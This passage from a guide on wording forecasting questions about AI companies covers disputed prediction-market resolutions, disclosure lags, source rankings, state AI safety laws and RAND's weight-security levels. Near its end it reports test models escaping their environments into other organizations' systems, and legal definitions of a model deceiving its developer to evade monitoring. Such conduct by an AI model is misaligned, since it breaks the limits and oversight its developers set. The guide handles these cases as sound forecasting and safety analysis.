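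Gil also considers who is harmed when a question is misaligned. The betting exchange Tradesports once ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched a missile, but the department declined to confirm the details the contract required, so the contract resolved No. Traders who had expected a launch lost money, although people reading the prices had received a useful forecast about missiles. If the traders had foreseen the department's silence, they would have bet on No, and the prices would have been much less useful to everyone else. Similarly, if a question requires a company to confirm its own safety failure, a low forecast may reflect only an expectation that the company will stay silent.

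### The Iran deal and the word "permanent"

A defined term can still cause a dispute. In 2026 Polymarket ran contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates, including June 15. The two countries announced an agreement the weekend before that deadline. By June 15, traders had bet more than $345 million on the contracts, and it was unclear whether anyone had won, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026).

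Polymarket's rules for its market on a permanent Iran peace deal required an agreement to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them (The Block, *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, 2026). Temporary agreements did not qualify (Chepkova, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, 2026).

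CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that the agreement declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Traders who had bet on Yes relied on the word "permanent". Those who had bet on No replied that the deal was interim, because the final agreement was still to come and Iran's nuclear program was unsettled. They also objected that the formal signing was on June 17, two days after the deadline.

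Polymarket refers such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token. By June 17, with voting still open, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes, and the June 15 contract resolved that way. That same day, President Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". The attacks were continuing when CTech covered the losing traders' complaints.

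Yes was a defensible answer on permanence, because the rules focused on what the agreement stated, and it stated that the end was permanent. The rules could hardly have required the peace to last, since nobody could have checked that by June 15. But they did not cover an agreement that declares a permanent end to the fighting and leaves the rest for later talks. That outcome was foreseeable after months of negotiation, and one sentence could have specified whether it counted. A question about whether an AI company will permanently stop a line of research needs a similar sentence, in case the company announces a permanent stop along with a review in 60 days.

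### Kalshi's student debt market

On the exchange Kalshi, the problem was that a contract's title was broader than its rules. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2022), filed with its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes a contract called "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" The rules required "broad-based" forgiveness, which the filing defines in detail. The maximum benefit had to be at least $5,000, and the program had to be open to all federal borrowers, apart from a list of permitted restrictions. Kalshi gave ten examples that would qualify and eight that wouldn't, and named particular bills in Congress.

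Forgiveness also had to come through a law or an executive order, and none of the eighteen examples tested that condition. On August 24, 2022, President Biden announced a plan to cancel student debt through the Department of Education. Kalshi then e-mailed its traders that forgiveness by other means, such as a presidential memo or a rule from the department, would not count. Without a law or an executive order, the market would stay open until January 2023 and resolve No, so traders who had correctly predicted the president's decision stood to lose because of how he carried it out. Kalshi apologized for the confusion and promised steps to prevent similar problems.

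The same restriction did less harm in a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. In *Before 1 November 2022, will an executive order be signed*, Epstein put the requirement for an executive order or law in the title, along with a minimum of $10,000 in forgiveness for at least ten million borrowers. The title is clumsy, but it made the condition hard to miss.

Kalshi could also have dropped the condition. Metaculus advises writers to remove complicating details that don't make a question more insightful, and the legal route mattered little to someone who wanted to know whether borrowers would owe less. The condition did make the contract easier to check, because official websites list every executive order and every new law. Writers can make the same mistake with questions about AI companies. A question's title might be about whether a company will test a model at all, while its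 criteria count only safety tests that appear in the report published with the model, because that report is easy to find.

### The case against long criteria

Kalshi's traders had pages of rules and were still surprised. Many forecasters won't read that much, and each added condition could exclude an event that most readers would count. Suppose each condition has a 2% chance of doing so. With ten independent conditions, the chance that at least one excludes such an event is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

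In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander collects cases in which traders felt cheated by technicalities. Polymarket defined an American invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion" of the country. In January 2026 the United States bombed Venezuela, captured its president and announced that it would run the country, and the market resolved No. Alexander regards most of these cases as honest ambiguity. He argues that the platforms already obsess over their rules and that nobody can specify every possible situation in advance. He adds that Polymarket and Kalshi resolve thousands of markets a month, so a few are bound to go wrong.

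The play-money site Manifold lets the person who writes a question also resolve it, often from a few lines of criteria. This makes questions quick to write and read, so Manifold has far more of them. But traders may have to forecast both what will happen and how the writer will resolve the question.

The Polymarket data give the objection some support, but only about length. Mahrous and Di Pietro found less trading on markets with longer descriptions, after accounting for topic and launch date. But they found more trading on markets with specific rules. They gave each market one point each for a named source, a date and a number, and subtracted one for vague phrases. Half of the markets with no points reached $1,000 in trading, compared with 83% of those with three points.

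Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in a market's rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with any edge-case clause had 3.8 times the odds of those without one, but among markets with such clauses, fuller coverage was associated with lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble, so markets that have them were already more likely to be disputed. These are correlations, and more than two-fifths of the sample consists of bets on cryptocurrency prices over 15-minute windows, so they are only a weak guide to questions about AI companies. They do suggest that writers should be specific and use short, plain sentences.

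It also helps to distinguish conditions from rulings. Each condition narrows the question, while a ruling only settles whether an edge case meets the existing conditions. The fifth draft about Company X has many rulings but only three conditions, and most forecasters could work from the title and those conditions alone. Metaculus recommends moving the more tedious details into the fine print for this reason.

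Question writers can also leave some ambiguity in on purpose. Gil argues that when a writer can't find clear wording that matches her concern, a trusted arbiter can resolve the question according to its spirit. This works well if forecasters can predict the arbiter's decisions. If they can't, they have to spend their time studying the arbiter, and some will prefer not to take part.

Alexander likes the idea of having language models write out pages of edge cases, which is tedious work for people, though he expects that a model will eventually make something up. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that drafts questions in stages. One AI agent proposes up to seven rough questions from each piece of source material, and another adds precise criteria. The system then rates each question's quality and lack of ambiguity as "bad",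 "meh", "good" or "great", and keeps only those rated "great" on both. This saves the writer a lot of work, but forecasters still have to read the resulting criteria.

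## What counts as evidence, and which date counts

The whistleblowing question about Company X is fairly easy to settle because it concerns a published policy, but most safety work happens out of public view. How a question about a private practice resolves depends on both whether the company does it and whether anyone outside finds out in time.

### One forecast for two events

Suppose a question writer wants to know whether Company X will hold a shutdown drill in 2027, an exercise in which staff practice switching off all the AI agents working inside the company. Her criteria require public evidence of the drill before January 1, 2028. A forecaster thinks the company is 70% likely to hold one. Companies don't always publicize such exercises, so he gives a drill only a 30% chance of becoming public in time. His forecast should be

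0.7 × 0.3 = 21%.

Suppose a forecaster thinks Company X is 70% likely to run a drill and, if it does, 30% likely to disclose it. His forecast for a disclosed drill is 21%, and anyone who sees only that number will conclude that he doesn't expect a drill. Another forecaster might think a drill 30% likely, with a 70% chance of disclosure. She would also say 21%, even though they disagree about whether a drill will happen. If Company X then started publishing quarterly safety updates, the first forecaster might double his estimate of the chance of disclosure to 60%. His forecast would double too, to 42%, although he had learned nothing new about drills.

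The writer can ask about the two parts separately:

- Before January 1, 2028, will Company X or an outside body state publicly whether the company held a shutdown drill in 2027?
- If so, will the statement show that it held one? (Without a statement, the resolver annuls this question.)

Suppose that if Company X holds no drill, there is a 5% chance it will say so. The forecaster's answer to the disclosure question is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 22.5%, and his answer to the drill question is 0.21 / 0.225, or about 93%. That is well above his initial 70% because companies are more likely to announce a drill than the lack of one. His answer to the drill question would be 70% only if disclosure were equally likely either way, as it might be if a regulator made every developer publicly answer yes or no. Without such a source, a survey can still ask how likely the drill is and leave the answer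 unscored.

### A sale in May and a filing in June

The difference between an event and its disclosure decided a large Polymarket contract in 2026. Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, owns more than 800,000 bitcoin and was known for never selling. Polymarket ran contracts on whether it would sell any by various dates. The May contract would resolve Yes if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on May 31. Under the rules, the main evidence was information from Strategy and the public record of bitcoin transactions, with credible news reports as a backup.

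Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The report's figures ran to 4 p.m. on May 31, so the sale took place at least eight hours before the deadline. The company filed the report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, the day after the deadline.

According to Galaxy (2026), a cryptocurrency investment firm, the price of a Yes share, which would pay $1 if the contract resolved Yes, then jumped from about 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought roughly 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents, believing the profit was guaranteed. At 1 p.m., Polymarket clarified that evidence of a sale would count only if it became public before the deadline. The price fell below one cent almost immediately.

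Traders challenged a No resolution twice, which sent the contract to the same kind of token-holder vote that settled the Iran contract. About 98.6% of the voting power went to No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. The contracts for June 30 and December 31 resolved Yes without a dispute. In July, two holders of Yes shares sued Polymarket and its chief executive in a New York court, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026).

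Galaxy calls the clarification a retroactive rule change. It held Yes shares, but the rules support its reading because they set a deadline for the sale but not for the evidence. The case for No is that a resolver looking at the contract when it expired would have found no sale. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that someone had proposed No before anyone noticed the filing. Either rule would have worked if Polymarket had chosen it before people bet. Galaxy recommends that platforms label every contract as event-based or confirmation-based when they list it, and never change the label.

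### Three ways to word the date

The same choice arises for the shutdown drill, and there are at least three ways to make it.

| Wording | Resolution criteria | How the Strategy contract would have resolved |
|---|---|---|
| By event date | Yes if Company X holds a shutdown drill in 2027, whenever the evidence appears | Yes |
| By disclosure date | Yes if public evidence that Company X held a shutdown drill in 2027 appears before January 1, 2028; otherwise No | No |
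| By event date, with a grace period | Yes if Company X holds a shutdown drill in 2027 and public evidence of it appears before July 1, 2028; otherwise No | Yes, with even one day of grace |

The event-date wording is closest to what the writer wants to know, but a question that uses it can never finally resolve No, because a former employee could still describe the drill in a memoir in 2035. This wording works best for events that are public as they happen, such as a model release. A question that uses the disclosure-date wording resolves promptly, but its forecasts will be like the 21% one, so its title should ask whether Company X will "publicly report" a drill.

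Sometimes people care about the disclosure itself. Metaculus gives the example of when the World Health Organization would announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic. It contrasts this with whether 2021 would be the hottest year on record according to NASA, where people want to know about the temperature and NASA is only a convenient source. For questions of the NASA kind, its checklist includes providing fallback sources.

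For most private practices, a grace period is the best compromise. Its length should depend on the disclosure lag, the time between an event and the first public evidence of it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a drill takes place by the end of 2027. If it does, he thinks the chance that it has become public is 30% at the end of 2027, 50% six months later and 55% after two years. His forecast would be 21% with no grace period, 35% with six months and 38.5% with two years. The first six months add 14 points, and the next year and a half adds only 3.5, which is too little to justify the wait.

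A grace period needs a few rules of its own:

- Forecasting closes when the event window does, on December 31, 2027, so that nobody can profit from reading the news first.
- A drill held in February 2028 doesn't count, even if the evidence appears in time.
- If a source gives only a vague date, such as "over the winter", the drill counts if the resolver thinks it more likely than not that it took place in 2027.

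A disclosure lag can affect AI questions just as it did the Strategy contract. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI denied it. A question with a July 31 deadline would have resolved No if it counted the date of disclosure. If it had allowed another month for evidence to appear, the resolver would have had to choose between the report and the denial.

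### When silence may count as No

Many questions resolve No simply because nobody has reported anything. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the event was to become public. The forecaster who started at 70% on the shutdown drill, and gave it a 30% chance of disclosure, should still think after a year of silence that it probably happened:

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 62%.

This leaves out the small chance that the company would have admitted it held no drill. A No resolution would then be wrong more often than right. If a drill had a 95% chance of becoming public, the same silence would lower his belief to about 10%. If the chance were 99%, his belief would fall to about 2%.

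A lack of public evidence can count as No when the event would almost certainly leave such evidence before the question resolves. This applies to product launches, changes to public web pages, and anything a company must publish by law. Silence is poor evidence about whether a company skipped a test, overruled its safety staff or had a security breach, because the people involved have reasons to keep quiet. For such events, the writer should explicitly ask whether the event will be publicly disclosed, not whether it will happen, or rely on a body that has access to the facts and must report whether or not the event occurred.

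When a question resolves No by default, the forecast for a rare event can be misleading. Suppose a breach has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of becoming public. The default No will nearly always be correct, but the forecast will be 0.6%, and a reader could easily mistake that for an estimate of how secure the company is.

The default matters even more when evidence is scarce for both answers. Suppose a forecaster puts a 70% chance on "yes" for the question "Will Company X follow its safety framework throughout 2027?" If the company breaks the framework, there is a 10% chance that the public will find out. If it follows the framework, there is a 20% chance that an outside audit will confirm it.

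| If no evidence appears, the question | Her forecast |
|---|---|
| Resolves Yes | 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 97% |
| Resolves No | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% |
| Closes without an answer | 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.03) = 82% |

None of these is her actual estimate of 70%, and the title could be worded identically in all three cases. With annulment as the default, the question would also go unscored 83% of the time. A writer who must choose a default should state it near the top of the criteria, and anyone quoting the forecast should include the default.

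The criteria should also specify what counts as silence. "No comment" counts, but a denial is a company statement that the resolver has to weigh. It also helps to list the places a resolver must search before declaring No, particularly if the resolver is an AI system, because AI systems have trouble establishing that something did not happen.

### Ranking the sources

When sources conflict, a resolver needs to know which to believe. The ranking below suits questions about whether a company did something. System cards are the safety reports that developers publish with their models.

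| Rank | Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public filings and reports required by law | Penalties for false statements | Cover only what the law asks for |
| 2 | System cards | Concern a particular model on a particular date | The company chooses most of the contents |
| 3 | Outside evaluators' reports | Less stake in a flattering result | Evaluators may see only what the company shows them |
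| 4 | Other company statements | Often the earliest evidence | Can be vague or self-serving |
| 5 | Press reports with named sources | Can contradict the company | The source may know only part of the story |
| 6 | Press reports with unnamed sources | Sometimes the only evidence of a failure | Readers can't check them |

The order is a judgment and should change with the question. A company knows best whether it ran a test, but an outside evaluator is a better authority on whether the results were reassuring. A company's admission that it broke its own rules also deserves more trust than its claim to have kept them.

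The gap between legally required documents and ordinary company statements has narrowed. California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban extends beyond official reports, so it should cover blog posts, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same ban, with penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

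A question writer can rank sources in the resolution criteria and have the resolver use the highest-ranked one that directly addresses the question. The criteria can also say that reports with unnamed sources count only if each of two news organizations has its own sources for the claim.

Under these rules, OpenAI's denial would have outranked the Financial Times report, and a question about whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team would have resolved No. Some writers will find that too generous to the company and could rank press reports above company denials for questions about embarrassing events, but a mistaken story could then produce a Yes. Either ranking is better than letting the resolver choose one after the event.

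### What the law makes developers disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice. All four produce documents that could settle a question, but only some are public.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Published July 2025; EU rules behind it apply from August 2, 2025 |
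| The public sees | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Safety framework; transparency reports; at least some results of annual audits | Whatever the company itself publishes |
| Only government is sure to see | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | The same | A report on each model before release; incident reports |
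| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| State's annual summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | – | – |

The laws in California and New York put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A question writer could decide which companies count by using the list of registered developers that New York must publish.

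Transparency reports are probably the most useful of these documents for forecasting. A large developer must publish one before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve as the report. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The question "Will Company X's next transparency report name an outside evaluator?" largely avoids the problem with the shutdown drill, because the report must cover outside evaluators even if none were involved. A 70% forecast therefore implies roughly a 70% chance that the company used one.

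The duty to publish doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for those models to the state, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them. Companies may also redact published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A question that relies on a transparency report should specify how it resolves if the relevant passage is missing.

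In some cases, the laws also make the lack of a published change better evidence that no change occurred. In California and New York, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A question about whether such a developer will materially change its framework in 2027 can therefore resolve No if no change from that year has been published by about a month after the year ends.

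Incident reports are much less useful. Both states exempt them from public-records laws, so the question "Will Company X report a critical safety incident to California in 2027?" can't be resolved from public sources unless the company or the press reveals the answer. The reporting deadlines run from when the company discovers an incident, or in New York from when it has good reason to believe one has occurred, so even a report filed on time may describe something that happened months earlier. The legal definitions of an incident are also narrow, which matters for questions about containment.

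Illinois will require independent safety audits from 2028, a source of evidence that the other two states lack. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, as the first state law to mandate such audits. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements to publish the results. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A question about whether Company X follows its framework could use the audit as its main source, but only if the question resolves late enough for the first audit to have appeared.

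The European code covers similar ground but is a weaker resolution source. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, is voluntary. Developers that sign up send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* (2025) notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. When the code came out, the AI Office was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

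These sources may change while a question is open. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York amended its law in March 2026, before the law took effect, and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make further rules. Under the amended act, the department can require companies to report or publish more. California and New York can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard in place of reports made under their own laws. A question that depends on a legal document should specify whether a successor counts.

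Question writers can use California's annual summary to ask about incidents without seeing the individual reports, for example by asking whether the 2028 summary will record at least one critical safety incident. The summary is anonymized, so it can't settle a question about a single company. It will cover incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous summary, whenever they happened, so an incident in late 2027 might first appear in the 2029 edition. The publication date is also uncertain. SB 53 requires the summaries "beginning January 1, 2027", which is looser than the deadline of "on or before January 1, 2027" that it sets for a separate review of its definitions. A question that closed in January could easily resolve No because the summary came out in March.

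## Questions about containment

Containing an AI model can mean preventing theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), keeping it inside its test environment (a closed-off computer system where staff try out what it can do), or limiting who may use it, for example to vetted security firms. A question about whether a company will have "a containment failure" can resolve differently under each meaning.

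| Event | Did someone steal the weights? | Did a model leave its test environment? | Did someone use the model without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and runs the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems | No | Yes | No |
| An approved customer lends a stranger its login | No | No | Yes |
| The company publishes the weights for anyone to download | No | No | No |

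If a company publishes a model's weights, many people would say that the company no longer contains the model, although nothing has failed. A question writer who cares about this case should ask directly whether the company will publish the weights.

The simplest fix is to leave out the word "containment" and ask about limits on use, weight security, or test environments. Limits on use are often the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether the public may sign up for a model.

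### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
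| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups; intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | A state that makes stealing the weights one of its main goals |

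RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It estimated which attackers could use each method and listed the minimum defenses for each security level (SL). The SL3 list includes a program to detect insider threats, two independent layers of security, and software that lets staff work with the weights but makes copying them harder. Each level also requires all the defenses of the levels below it.

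"Company X is at SL3" could mean that its defenses would stop a criminal gang, or that it has taken every measure on RAND's SL3 list. A company could complete the list and still lose its weights to a gang that finds a new method. The claim also needs to specify a setting, because security could be much better in one setting than in another. RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect a model, including training, internal use and service to the public.

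### Why outsiders can't verify a level

A question about whether a company's defenses would stop a certain attacker fails the clairvoyance test, because someone who can see the future sees only the attacks that happen, and an intelligence agency may never make the company its top priority. Asking about the listed defenses instead avoids that problem, but companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimates the leading companies' security levels because nobody states them publicly. RAND calls judging real systems against the levels "a challenging and even controversial task" and says that its lists are not a compliance regime.

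A lack of known thefts doesn't reveal much either. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew about. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 50% likely that Company X could stop a criminal gang. She puts the chance of a publicly confirmed theft within a year at 0.3% if it could and 3% if it couldn't. After a year without one, her belief should rise to

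(0.5 × 0.997) / (0.5 × 0.997 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 50.7%.

A confirmed theft would lower it to about 9%, but she will probably wait a long time for one. RAND's report mentions one clear leak of a leading model and a second, more debatable one, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral.

Question writers therefore need something observable to stand in for the level.

| Stand-in | Possible question | Main weakness |
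|---|---|---|
| Audit report | Will an outside auditor publicly state that Company X meets RAND's SL3 list? | The auditor may have examined only some of the systems |
| Certification | Will the systems that store Company X's weights hold Level 3 of CMMC, the US Defense Department's security certification? | It covers only part of the SL3 list |
| Stated level | Will Company X state that it has reached SL3? | The company may grade itself generously |
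| Confirmed theft | Will Company X confirm that someone stole its weights? | Most thefts may never come to light |

An audit is the best of the four if its public summary names the standard and the systems that the auditor examined. Certification is easier to check, but a company might want a CMMC certificate mainly to win defense contracts, which would make the question partly about its sales plans. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, may eventually give auditors a more suitable standard for the highest level. It sets requirements for systems that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state attacks. That is a weaker test than "can likely thwart", the phrase RAND uses for SL1 to SL4, so anyone writing a question about SL5 should specify which document it relies on.

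Stated levels have a similar problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in 2026, sets out a second set of five levels, this one for protecting knowledge about how to build models. A company that says it has reached "RAND level 3" could mean either set. It might instead describe its security in its own terms, as Anthropic has with the phrase "unlikely to be able to steal", and then the resolver has to decide whether that description is equivalent to a RAND level.

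### Models that leave their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The news site The Record reports that OpenAI's models forced their way out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, whereas Anthropic's models reached the internet through a path left open by mistake and treated what they found there as part of the exercise. Anthropic's models gained access to three organizations' systems on three occasions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026).

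| Draft wording | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Will a model escape from its test environment? | Yes | Unclear, because the way out was open |
| Will a model knowingly attack a real organization? | Unclear, because it depends on what the model knew | Probably no |
| Will a model under test gain unauthorized access to another organization's systems? | Yes | Yes |

The last wording works best because the affected organization can confirm the break-in, whatever the model believed and however it got out. It leaves out a model that reaches the internet but does nothing there. A writer who wants to include that case could ask about any unapproved internet connection, but companies may not announce connections that caused no harm.

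Some tests prompt a model to break out of a mock environment inside a real one. The criteria should exclude success in such a test unless the model also leaves the outer environment. Otherwise, a company could cause the question to resolve Yes by publishing good research on containment.

Anthropic's incidents also took a long time to become public. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by McKerchar, reports that the company found them only because it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. The earliest was in April, and the public learned of it on July 30, so a question with a June 30 deadline would have needed a grace period for the incident to count.

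The review gives a rough base rate of one incident per 47,000 runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. If that rate continued and incidents were independent, 100,000 more such runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one. But the rate may not continue, because Anthropic has changed its practices, and incidents may not be independent, because one faulty setup can cause several. Even so, a yes to "Will any AI company have such an incident in 2027?" may be too likely for the question to be interesting. Forecasters would have more room to disagree if asked about each company separately, or about incidents at a company that had already reported one.

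The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs an incident database that sorts events into AI "incidents" and "hazards". The database is useful for finding cases, but a resolver shouldn't treat its labels as final. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) labels Anthropic's case an incident because the harm was real and not just potential. An AI system generated that label, and the label concerns harm, not whether a model left its environment.

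### Two cases from October 2026

On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems but said that nobody had reached its source code or model weights. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that the agents also reached contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records.

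Earlier that month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Here is how five draft questions would have resolved if they had been open that autumn:

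| Draft wording | Cathedral and Anthropic | Recorder at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Will the company have a security breach? | Yes | Yes, for most readers |
| Will an outsider enter its computer systems without permission? | Disputed | No |
| Will an outsider reach customer information? | Yes | No |
| Will anyone obtain confidential information about its models without permission? | Disputed | Unclear |
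| Will anyone copy its model weights without permission? | No | No |

"Security breach" is the worst wording, because it resolves Yes in both cases even though there is no sign that anyone took a model. A reader who took that Yes to mean stolen weights would be misled.

The phrase "without permission" leaves room for dispute over whether Cathedral's access counts. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic program that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, but 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic accused it of not fully following the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A resolver would have to decide whether breaking the rules of an authorized test makes the access unauthorized, and whether Anthropic's accusation is enough evidence that Cathedral broke them. The question writer can settle this beforehand by stating that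 all access by outside testers counts, or that none does.

The recorder complicates questions about confidential information because the charge covers attempts to intercept conversations as well as successful interception. Even a conviction might not show that the device captured anything useful. Such a device could still do damage because, as RAND notes, a brief conversation can be enough to reveal some insights into how a model works. A conversation can't reveal the weights of a leading model, which RAND expects to take up terabytes. Question writers who want to cover both kinds of secret should state this and set separate criteria for each.

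The engineer's case also shows why dates matter. OpenAI found the device on September 30 and said he had planted it a few days earlier. He was arrested on October 9. The planting would not count toward a question about breaches "in October 2026", though many forecasters would remember the case as an October event.

### Borrowing the legal definitions

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". A question writer might borrow that definition, since lawyers drafted it and companies have to apply it. The definitions in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* are nearly identical, and each has four parts.

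| What a developer must report | What that leaves out |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury | A theft in which nobody gets hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | In general, harm to 50 people or fewer and damage of $1 billion or less |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | A break-in at another company that injures nobody |
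| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | An escape without deception; deception in a test designed to provoke it |

A developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights as a critical safety incident unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. Cathedral's entry and the recorder don't meet the definition either. Anthropic's test incidents don't seem to meet it, since the models were mistaken about where they were and there is no suggestion that they deceived anyone. OpenAI's case is harder to classify because its model got past the company's controls, and a resolver would have to make a difficult judgment about whether it did so by deception. Neither law defines "loss of control".

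SB 53 has a second, broader definition of "critical safety incident" for its rules on whistleblowers. Under this definition, unauthorized access to weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That might cover an ordinary theft of weights, but whether a company has lost property when it still has its own copy is debatable. The law excludes a fall in the value of the company's shares. A question that cites "a critical safety incident under SB 53" therefore has to name the section.

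Parts of the definitions are more useful to a question writer than the whole. The phrase "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" weights is a good checklist of things that can go wrong, and she can use it without the requirement that somebody gets hurt. She may also want to drop "access", which could include an employee who opens a file without clearance and does nothing with it. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception is also worth adapting. She should copy any wording she borrows into the question, because both laws may change. The question should not rely on the reports, because they stay confidential.

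### Two finished questions

Each of these questions is a question group covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Forecasting closes on December 31, 2027, and the questions allow a grace period for evidence.

| Part | Stolen weights | Test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will public evidence before July 1, 2028, show that someone copied the company's private model weights without permission in 2027? | Will public evidence before July 1, 2028, show that the company's model entered another organization's systems without permission during training or testing in 2027? |
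| Resolution criteria | Yes if (a) in 2027 a person or AI system copied most or all of the weights of a Claude, GPT or Gemini model to storage outside the control of the company and its authorized partners, (b) the company had neither published those weights nor allowed the copy, and (c) qualifying evidence appears before July 1, 2028. Otherwise No. | Yes if (a) in 2027 a model that the company was training or testing gained access to a non-public computer system of another organization, (b) that organization had not agreed to it, and (c) qualifying evidence appears before July 1, 2028. Otherwise No. |
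| Qualifying evidence | A statement by the company or a government agency; a criminal conviction; or reports by two news organizations, each with its own sources, even if the company denies them | The same, or a statement by the affected organization |
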